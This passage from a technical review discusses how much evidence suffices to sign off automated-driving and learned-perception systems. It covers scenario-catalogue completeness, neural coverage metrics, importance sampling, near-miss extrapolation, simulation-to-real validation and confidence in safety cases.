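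The estimate falls to zero once every known type has appeared at least twice, but this does not prove that the catalogue is complete. A more cautious team can freeze the catalogue and collect a fresh batch of m scenarios, with m fixed in advance. If none belongs to a new type, the combined probability of all missing types is below 3/m at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A batch of 30,000 gives a limit of one in 10,000, however many types are missing.

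These calculations assume that the scenarios are drawn independently from the traffic the car will meet. A hundred scenarios from one traffic jam are closer to one independent draw than to a hundred. Hauer and colleagues also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in mountains.

### Letting a network define the types

Whether a scenario counts as new depends on how finely scenarios are divided into types. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to group three-second recordings from highD by the movements of up to nine vehicles. They built catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 groups and applied Hauer and colleagues' rule to each, assuming a hypothetical new type that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios.

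| Groups | Scenarios required for 95% |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

Roßberg and colleagues had about 14,000 recordings, which would be enough to count as complete with 64 groups but not with 128. They conclude that the number of groups matters, which contradicts Hauer and colleagues' finding. Finer groups are rarer, so they take longer to find.

Much of the increase, however, probably comes from having to find known groups again. The rule of three gives a requirement of about 30,000 if the rarest group appeared only once among the 9,841 recordings used to train the network. With one such group, Good–Turing would put the probability that a new recording belongs to an unseen group at about one in 10,000. The 128-group catalogue may therefore be nearly complete for traffic like that in the recordings, even though it fails the test.

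Clustering has its own weaknesses as a way to find missing types. The network assigns every new recording to the nearest existing group, however poor the fit. Its reconstruction error was about eleven times higher on new recordings than on its training recordings, so the groups describe unfamiliar traffic much less well. Roßberg and colleagues had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which means that a frequency of one in 1,000 in their data does not correspond to the same frequency on the road.

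An engineer can also look for gaps by comparing the tests with a list of situations from another source. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 kinds of conflict from a large American study of human driving. People label a small number of ten-second clips, a model that interprets both images and text labels many more, and a smaller network learns to reproduce those labels with less computation. Any labelling errors carry over into the coverage figure. A list based on human drivers may also omit situations that only driverless cars create, such as a whole fleet stopping in traffic at once.

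### Stopping when nothing new appears

Simulators can produce scenarios much faster than recording cars can collect them. The newest kind uses a world model, a neural network that generates a driving scene and continues it in response to what the car does. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing in these simulators. The testing team stops when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrow. The team sets a limit for each of these three measures. It must also have tested every required condition and kept the share of faulty runs low.

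Runs count only if they pass an audit, because a simulated crash may have nothing to do with the car. For example, a car may make an emergency stop because the simulator's map has a disconnected edge. A run may also show daytime traffic with no pedestrians when the tester requested a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night. Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events that Cui and colleagues took from a traffic simulator, 690 were artefacts of the simulation.

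They compared several ways of choosing 100 of these events. Choosing for coverage alone gave 58 artefacts and 17 genuine failures. Their method, which also accounts for risk, realism and likely artefacts, gave 99 genuine failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage (22.9% compared with 24.3%). A team that rewarded testers for coverage alone could therefore collect a lot of worthless evidence.

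Cui and colleagues demonstrated the stopping rule on events they had constructed to resemble a world model's output, and testing stopped after 66 runs. As they describe it for this demonstration, the rule tracks coverage, new kinds of failure and artefacts, but not the width of the interval. That omission matters because even 66 independent runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 4.4%. The method also picked these runs partly for their risk, so the share that failed is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in traffic.

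The rule also depends on deciding whether two failures are the same kind. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly on only 41%, and most disagreements were about duplicates. The audit identified artefacts perfectly, so that part of the rule may be more dependable than the count of new failures.

### Why the curve can flatten too early

If new scenario types stop appearing, the team may have tested nearly everything, or its generator may be unable to produce anything else. Suppose the generator produces 50 types equally often, but the roads contain 500. After 400 runs, there is a 98% chance that all 50 have appeared. Coverage has then stopped growing and the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero, but 450 types remain untested, and more runs from the same generator would not reveal this gap.

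In a milder case from their demonstration, Cui and colleagues selected runs only for risk, and the stopping rule ended testing early, after the runs had covered a narrow range of situations.

A generator can also leave gaps by failing to finish difficult runs. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from a world model, using two driving systems and six descriptions of the conditions. Only 304 finished. One driving system completed 84 of its 90 five-second runs but only 58 of its 90 runs of 7.5 seconds. For one set of conditions, it did not respond in any of the 15 longer runs. A team that counted requests instead of completed runs would record those conditions as covered.

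A team can check whether its test generator is too narrow by taking scenario types from an independent source, such as crash reports, and counting how many the generator has produced. If many are missing, a flat curve does not justify ending the tests.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

High coverage is a reason to stop testing only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults. Researchers have studied this link mainly for neuron coverage (the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate) and related measures.

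Some results support neuron coverage as a measure. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, using it to guide the generation of test inputs made them more varied. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests which activated more of a network's critical pathways also failed more often, and the correlation was statistically significant for every network tested. But the study chose those pathways using a method for locating faults, so its result is weaker evidence for measures that count all neurons equally.

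Many of the early successes also involved adversarial inputs. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for such inputs, rather than the high coverage, probably found the faults.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the effect of coverage more directly. They took existing methods of generating adversarial inputs and added a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a more uneven mix of predictions.

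*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, for a network that classifies small photographs. Sets with more adversarial images tended to score lower on one of the most demanding coverage measures (correlation −0.54). *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks and found that those with higher neuron coverage tended to score slightly worse on one measure of resistance to altered inputs (correlations between −0.16 and −0.29).

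Natural images matter more than adversarial ones for sign-off. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* used natural images from four datasets to test five networks. Many errors can share one cause, so the researchers grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

They did find a positive correlation with the diversity of the images. To measure diversity, they used a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then calculated the volume that these lists span. An image that closely resembles another adds almost nothing to the volume. A team can calculate this without access to the network under test, which is useful when a supplier keeps its network secret. The measure helps a team choose between two test sets of the same size, but it has no natural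 maximum to serve as a stopping point.

Neural Coverage, a newer measure introduced in 2023, has a similar problem. It is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that it has no upper limit and can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the first two tests are still in the set.

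Adding a test can lower a Neural Coverage score, so the method ignores any test that would do so. The result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. An engineer could not sensibly compare such a score with a fixed acceptance criterion.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage means finding more faults. They created 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered copies, which the inventors of Neural Coverage had assumed to be the weaker test set, exposed 46. This small difference undermines the ranking that the inventors used to judge coverage measures. A set of unusual images may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary situations untested, so a team has reason to measure fault-finding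 and coverage separately.

There is much less evidence for scenario coverage. In Cui and colleagues' constructed set of events, 100 events chosen for coverage alone revealed 47 failures of all six kinds, while 100 chosen for realism alone revealed 70 failures of only three kinds. This suggests that choosing for coverage can reveal more kinds of failure even when it reveals fewer failures overall. But a random selection revealed 71 failures of five kinds, so the benefit over random selection was small.

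### Full coverage and the remaining risk

Full coverage means that a team has tried everything in its catalogue. It does not limit the risk, because a type counts as covered however often the car fails in it. To estimate a failure rate, the team must also weight each type by how often it occurs. If known type i makes up a share p<sub>i</sub> of scenarios and causes harm in a fraction f<sub>i</sub> of them, the chance of harm per scenario is at most

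Σ p<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub> + U

where U is the combined probability of all types missing from the catalogue. This assumes the worst, that every scenario of a missing type causes harm. Showing that U is below a limit p takes about 3/p fresh scenarios with no new type, the same number as the rule of three requires for trials without failure.

Coverage can still make the evidence easier to collect. Cars with human drivers can record the scenarios, and the records remain useful after a software update, whereas test miles apply only to the version tested. But the car under test may get into situations that human drivers avoid. Each type of scenario must also be narrow enough for one failure rate to describe it.

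A catalogue that looks complete can leave out a serious danger. Suppose a car meets one scenario a minute, and the team ignores any type that occurs less than once in 100,000 scenarios. A type just below that threshold would occur about once every 1,700 hours. If the car killed somebody on one in a hundred of those occasions, this type alone would cause one death in about 170,000 hours, or roughly 4 million miles at 25 miles an hour. That rate is about 22 times RAND's benchmark for human drivers.

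## Making rare failures appear sooner in tests

A danger that kills somebody once in 4 million miles will probably not show up in an ordinary test programme, and simulating ordinary traffic does not solve the problem. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) considers a limit of one severe outcome per 10 million simulated runs. A car exactly at that limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a severe outcome, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a car meets the limit. Engineers can learn more from each test by making dangerous situations more frequent, studying milder events, or replacing road miles with simulated ones. All three approaches rely on an assumption in place of the missing miles, and that assumption also needs evidence.

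### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, then giving each result less weight to compensate. If a situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the tests, its weight is W(x) = P(x)/q(x). After n tests, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ W(x<sub>i</sub>)C<sub>i</sub>

where C<sub>i</sub> is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

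Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously close on one drive in 10,000, and the car crashes on one in 100 of those drives and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million drives. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million ordinary drives. If the team makes the other vehicle cut in on half of all drives, it gets 100 crashes in 20,000 drives. Each crash is then weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their frequency in the test, which is (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. The estimated crash rate is (100 × 1/5,000)/20,000, or one per million drives.

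The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. The 10,000 drives without a cut-in each have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If none of them ends in a crash, the rule of three shows only that fewer than three in 10,000 such drives would. The estimate is correct on average if the tests can produce every situation in which the car might crash. But a team that has misjudged the danger will usually get an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

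The weights also depend on how often each event occurs in real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the team believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and further tests will not reveal the error.

Myers and Saigol propose a simpler version for regulators. The tester can run as many tests of each scenario type as it likes, if the instances within each type are representative of real traffic. The regulator divides the permitted rate of harm by how often the type occurs. If the limit is one severe outcome in 10 million hours and a cut-in happens every 100 hours, the car may fail in one of every 100,000 cut-ins. Showing this takes 300,000 cut-ins without a failure, rather than 30 million hours of driving.

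### Training traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic involves too many vehicles and movements for an engineer to list the dangerous combinations by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to find them by deciding when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move while the rest of the traffic behaves normally. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, failed in a related experiment because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no information about crashes. Training succeeded after the researchers discarded the harmless moments, which were more than 99% of the total.

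The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
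| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove around an empty track while a simulator supplied the other vehicles.

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes had unequal weights, so the team needed about 290 of them to match the precision of 30 crashes in natural traffic.

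Feng and colleagues checked their weighting against 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic. The crash rates, types and severities agreed within the precision of the estimates. Traffic from a different training scheme had led to an underestimate of the crash rate, and the same kind of comparison exposed the error. This is a good check on the arithmetic but not on the simulator, because both sets of results come from it. The simulations covered moving vehicles and road layouts, but not weather.

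Later work from the same group compares the simulated traffic with real crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of the urban track. The estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular moment, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

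*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) reports that human drivers in its simulated traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled real statistics, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. A stronger test would be to predict the crash record of a city whose data wasn't used in the adjustment.

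The estimated crash rate also seems to depend on more than the car. The 21 million natural tests in the table imply only about 1.4 crashes per million runs for the Autoware software that Feng and colleagues tested on the same track. The software, the route and the simulated traffic may all have contributed to the difference.

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, which is a more basic limitation for learned components. Their crash rate therefore reflects how the car responds to a pedestrian it knows about, but not how often its detector misses one.

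The same project tests 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in, with 33 to 99 cases each. It aims for 95% confidence that a car that passes every case has the skill. That figure assumes that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, but most of the autopilots Li and colleagues examined were not that consistent.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and a car's sensors can record how close each one came. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. It reaches zero when they crash.

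Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict rare floods, provides a way to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. The analyst picks a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and fits a curve to the conflicts that come closer than that. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale σ reflects how far conflicts typically go past the threshold, and its shape ξ describes how quickly the closest ones become rare. The probability that a conflict past the threshold becomes a crash is

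(1 + ξu/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>

Multiplying this by the number of such conflicts per mile gives a crash rate. The result is extremely sensitive to ξ, as the table shows for u = 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.4.

| Shape ξ | Conflicts that become crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 in 110 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 66,000 |
| −0.27 | none |

At −0.27 the fitted curve ends just before contact, so crashes appear to be impossible.

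Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested this kind of extrapolation on ordinary human traffic at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, using a model trained on recordings of real driving. At one junction, ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five repeats. The average predictions nevertheless fell within the 95% interval for the true crash rate at all five junctions. When the researchers pooled the conflicts before fitting the curve, the predictions fell within the interval at three junctions.

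This is encouraging but weak evidence. The police records covered only three years, so at a junction with one crash a year, any prediction from 0.2 to 2.9 counted as correct. The published formula also scales the crash probability by the number of hours but leaves out the number of conflicts past the threshold in each hour, which a full calculation would include.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to sensor data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes one study that used this data to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A later section covers similar extrapolation for rare outputs of language models.

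Extrapolating from mild failures to severe ones works only if they have the same causes. A car that brakes slightly late will have many near misses and, when it brakes later still, a crash. But a car that fails to detect people in dark clothing may drive normally until it hits someone. If a car has both faults, fixing the braking will sharply reduce near misses but leave the car just as dangerous to people in dark clothing.

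An analyst can partly test this condition by fitting the curve to the milder conflicts and checking whether it predicts the number of very close ones. The analyst can also check crash reports to see whether crashes began in the same way as the near misses. Even then, a conversion rate from human traffic may not apply to a driverless car, because Waymo's remaining crashes differ in type from those of human drivers.

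Hard braking is more difficult to interpret than time to collision. A car that brakes hard for a child has worked correctly, and a car that never detects the child does not brake at all. The number of hard-braking events can therefore fall because the car drives more smoothly or because it detects fewer people.

Myers and Saigol suggest measuring minor outcomes, such as reduced safety margins, when severe ones are too rare to count. They cite a common workplace safety principle that minor and major accident rates rise and fall together. This principle can justify treating minor outcomes as a warning, but an engineer cannot use it to work out how many reduced margins correspond to one death.

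### Why fewer driver takeovers do not show safety

Zhao and colleagues reject a falling count of takeovers by safety drivers as evidence of safety, partly because the count depends on the driver as well as the car.

Suppose that in 100,000 miles an old version of the driving software makes ten dangerous errors and the driver catches nine. The new version makes six, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only three. Takeovers have fallen by two-thirds, while uncaught errors have risen from one to three. Without a driver, every error would go uncaught, so the real improvement is the 40% fall in dangerous errors. A company could also reduce takeovers by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

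Comparing takeovers with crashes causes similar problems, because the comparison is fair only if every takeover prevented a crash. Feng and colleagues compared one takeover per 50,000 miles, for the best automated cars in California's 2021 reports, with one crash per 530,000 miles for human drivers. They acknowledged criticism of the measure but still used it to support their view that the cars were much less safe than people.

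Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers and found the resulting forecasts useful for planning tests. But the forecasts cannot support sign-off of the latest version, because the trend may not have continued. To rely on the trend, a company would need evidence that every update makes the car safer, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone can provide such evidence.

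They think the forecast would be better used as a source of prior confidence θ in a conservative Bayesian calculation. The company would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the record and add the dangerous moments that drivers missed. It would also have to show that forecasts made with 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

### What a simulated mile is worth

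By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. How much simulated miles count as evidence depends on how well a simulated result predicts the real result of the same test. If they counted as much as road miles, 10 billion without a death would be 36 times the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires.

Engineers can measure this by running some tests in both settings. They then correct the simulator's average:

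estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined version of this estimate. With unlimited simulation, each paired real test is worth 1/(1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>) real tests used without simulation, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

| Correlation ρ | Value of each paired real test |
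|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

More simulation can narrow the confidence interval only so far, because the correction for differences between simulated and real results is itself uncertain. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm on 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and on up to 700 more in simulation only. The confidence interval became 14% narrower, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. In a similar experiment with another controller, they increased the extra simulations to 50,000, but with their best method the interval had almost stopped narrowing by 5,000. Simulation did not help when real and simulated results were uncorrelated.

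These methods estimate averages, such as how often the arm succeeds, and Luo and colleagues leave rare failures to separate work. For rare failures, the number of real tests severely limits how low a failure rate the methods can establish. Suppose a pedestrian detector completes a billion simulated encounters without a miss, and the team repeats 3,000 of them on a track, also without a miss. The simulated miss rate is below three in a billion. But the track tests show only that, of the encounters the detector passes in simulation, it would fail fewer than one in 1,000 on the track. The combined limit is therefore still about one in 1,000, which the track tests alone would have established.

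A team can claim more only by assuming a smaller gap between simulation and reality. To justify that assumption, it has to check the simulator on the kind of event the claim is about, because accuracy in one respect does not guarantee accuracy in another. In Leeds, a standard rule-based traffic model and the learned one both reproduced traffic volumes. The rule-based model's conflicts led to zero or invalid crash predictions at every junction, although earlier studies had obtained useful predictions after adjusting the model to local traffic. The learned model produced realistic conflicts but not realistic crashes.

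Counting the learned model's crashes directly gave estimates of zero crashes a year at three junctions, 1,752 at a fourth and 47,304 at a fifth. The true rates were between 0.3 and 2.7 a year. One crash in five simulated hours scales up to 1,752 a year, so the zeros and perhaps the single crash could be due to chance. Chance cannot explain the 47,304, which comes from 27 crashes in five hours. Liu, Prato and Markkula suspect that the model had seen too few crashes in training to learn how people cause them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulated ones.

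Engineers can also use a simulator without assuming it is accurate. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, treat each real trial as a bet against possible values of the failure rate. The simulator helps set the size of each bet, but only real results determine whether it wins. The method rules out a value once the money bet against it has grown twentyfold. A poor simulator widens the interval of remaining values but does not invalidate it. In their experiments, the intervals were about half as wide as those from other methods.

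That safeguard limits how much the method helps with rare failures. In a bet against a failure rate of p, each failure-free trial can multiply the winnings by at most 1/(1 − p). A twentyfold gain therefore takes about 3/p failure-free trials, as in the rule of three. Even with a perfect simulator, a detector that is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would need about 3,000 real encounters without a miss.

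## Judging confidence in a safety case

Even 3,000 real encounters without a miss support a claim about the detector only if the encounters resemble real traffic, the labels are right, and the manufacturer sells the version that the team tested. Engineers set out these conditions in a safety case, and a reviewer has to judge whether the whole argument is strong enough. The reviewer can express that judgement in several ways, and each implies a different point at which to stop gathering evidence.

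### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. The table shows an invented fragment of a safety case for a detector that may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | On country roads in daylight, the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 |
| Subclaim 1 | It missed nobody in 3,000 test encounters |
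| Subclaim 2 | The test encounters resemble those on country roads |
| Subclaim 3 | The released version is the one that the team tested |
| Inference | If all three subclaims are true, the rule of three supports the top claim at 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Test recordings with checked labels, a survey of pedestrians on country roads, software release records |
| Defeater A | All the pedestrians in the test were adults |
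| Defeater B | A pilot car with the same detector missed four people in 1,000 encounters |

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for a British defence laboratory to use in safety cases for learned sensors, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater, such as A, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, while a rebutting defeater, such as B, is a reason to think the claim is false. A detector with a miss rate exactly at the limit would miss four or more people in 1,000 encounters only about 2% of the time, so the team could not dismiss B as bad luck without investigating it.

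The team could answer A by running more tests with children. Limiting the claim to adults would not be sensible, because children use the same roads.

The inference also needs support, because the rule of three assumes independent encounters. In Bloomfield and colleagues' notation, a "side claim" next to each inference states the conditions under which it holds. Reviewers can easily miss these conditions if nobody writes them down.

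### What AMLAS covers

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-known method for building such a case for a learned component, and Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, the team produces evidence and then fills in a template argument. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one.

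The second stage turns a requirement for the car into one for the network. In one of the guidance's examples, the car must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. For the network, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A team using that rule would have to show that 10% is accurate enough for the rest of the car to brake correctly.

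AMLAS specifies where a reviewer can find each kind of evidence, but not how much is enough. Hawkins and colleagues expect acceptable risk targets to come from domain experts or regulations, as inputs to the process. The template for the first stage includes the assumption that the requirements given to the network are correct, which must be argued in the safety case for the whole car. The team therefore stops when it has completed all six arguments and a reviewer accepts that the evidence in each is sufficient.

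Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply AMLAS to a road-sign detector. They explain that accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety because a detector might correctly read a motorway sign meant only for vehicles taking the next exit, but put it in the wrong place and cause the car to stop abruptly. They designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples rather than large language models, so safety cases for frontier models need different templates.

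### Counting the doubts that remain

The simplest measure of confidence is the share of known defeaters, or reasons for doubt, that the team has eliminated. It comes from eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as the team eliminates them. If a team has identified ten defeaters and answered seven, its confidence is "seven out of ten".

That figure is not a probability, and it is easy to inflate. Adding ten trivial defeaters and answering them all would raise it to 17 out of 20. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reasons for including or dismissing it.

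Language models can now generate defeaters in large numbers. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 of them, written for the safety cases of a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. One is that the cruise control relies on a learned component whose internal workings nobody has analysed, so its failures may be impossible to predict. No team can fully answer this for a large network, so it can only limit the consequences, for example with a separate monitor, and accept the residual risk.

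The team can stop when it has answered or openly accepted every serious defeater and new reviewers find no others. This rule has the same weakness as stopping when no new scenario types appear, because reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same problems.

### Passing probabilities up the argument

Another approach is to give each subclaim a probability and calculate the probability of the claim above it. The result depends heavily on how the subclaims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, illustrate this with three subclaims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

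| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and any dependence is possible | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| All must be true, and each makes the next more likely | 90% × 89% × 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of situations (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
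| Each supports the whole claim, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim by independent means | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The doubt about a subclaim is one minus the confidence in it. In the pedestrian fragment all three subclaims must be true, so one of the first three rows applies. The last row would suit a claim supported separately by simulation and by track tests, but only if they could not both be wrong for the same reason. If one team had labelled the images for both, a shared labelling mistake could undermine both.

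The cautious calculations become useless in a large case. If 100 subclaims must all be true and the assessor is 99% sure of each, the product is 37% and the first row gives zero. The cruise-control case has 317 elements. Bloomfield and Rushby once used these two calculations throughout a case but now recommend them only for particular steps.

When subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, an assessor can draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how the probability of each statement depends on others. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the answers used to mark a software test are unreliable. A correct system passes 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. The 33% falls to 13% if the specification must also score high in a separate check of whether it is clear enough to test against. They invented the probabilities, but the same problem affects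 a detector, because its test relies on labels that may be wrong.

The implied rule is to stop gathering evidence when confidence in the top claim reaches a threshold. Somebody still has to choose that threshold and decide how to handle the remaining doubt.

### The cost of a small doubt

Regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its main protection software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted that figure, but testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

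At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident a failure rate was no worse than one in 10,000, they could treat it as certain to be no worse than one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid.

Suppose an assessor has a doubt x that the probability of failure is below y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the component fails with probability y if the claim is true, and on every demand if it is false. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

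(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

To support one failure in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, the assessor needs

x = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009

which means 99.91% confidence in the stricter claim. "Fairly confident" is nowhere near enough.

The worst-case probability of failure is never smaller than the assessor's doubt. If an assessor is 95% confident that the pedestrian detector misses at most one person in 10,000, the worst-case probability of a miss is about one in 20. That is roughly the limit in the earlier example for a detector with an independent thermal sensor as backup. Meeting aviation's limit of one failure in a billion would require a doubt smaller than one in a billion, which nobody could justify by judgement alone.

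A short test can greatly reduce the worst-case probability of failure, because a component that fails on every demand would fail the first one. With 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 2,000, the worst-case probability is about one in 95 before testing and about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. The stopping rule is to test until this figure meets the acceptance criterion. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor's original claim must be stricter than the criterion.

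### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is none. Subjective logic keeps these apart by splitting an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, u is one.

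*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In testing, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. The formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is also narrow, about 94.8% to 96.4%.

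The sample is large enough to estimate the rate precisely for cones like those in the dataset, but it doesn't show that the dataset resembles real construction sites or that its labels are right. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add further uncertainty to the opinion, to cover doubts about matters such as the dataset's quality. If an assessor moves a fifth of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty for this reason, belief falls to 0.76 and uncertainty rises to 0.20. Testing ten times as many cones from the same source would cut the original uncertainty from 0.0008 to 0.00008, but only evidence about the dataset could reduce the added uncertainty.

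A belief of 0.9558 is close to the chance that the network finds the next cone, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the network meets its acceptance criterion. These results would make success almost certain if the network had to find 93% of cones, and failure almost certain if it had to find 97%. The opinion would be the same in both cases, so the team should compare the detection rate with the criterion before forming an opinion about the claim.

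Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then update the opinion as the car drives in a simulator. A monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for any frame in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Each violation lowers belief immediately, while frames without violations raise it gradually. This rule is deliberately harsher than a Bayesian update. The monitor gets the position of every cone from the simulator, so a car on a real road would need another way to identify missed cones. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they may show the same cones.

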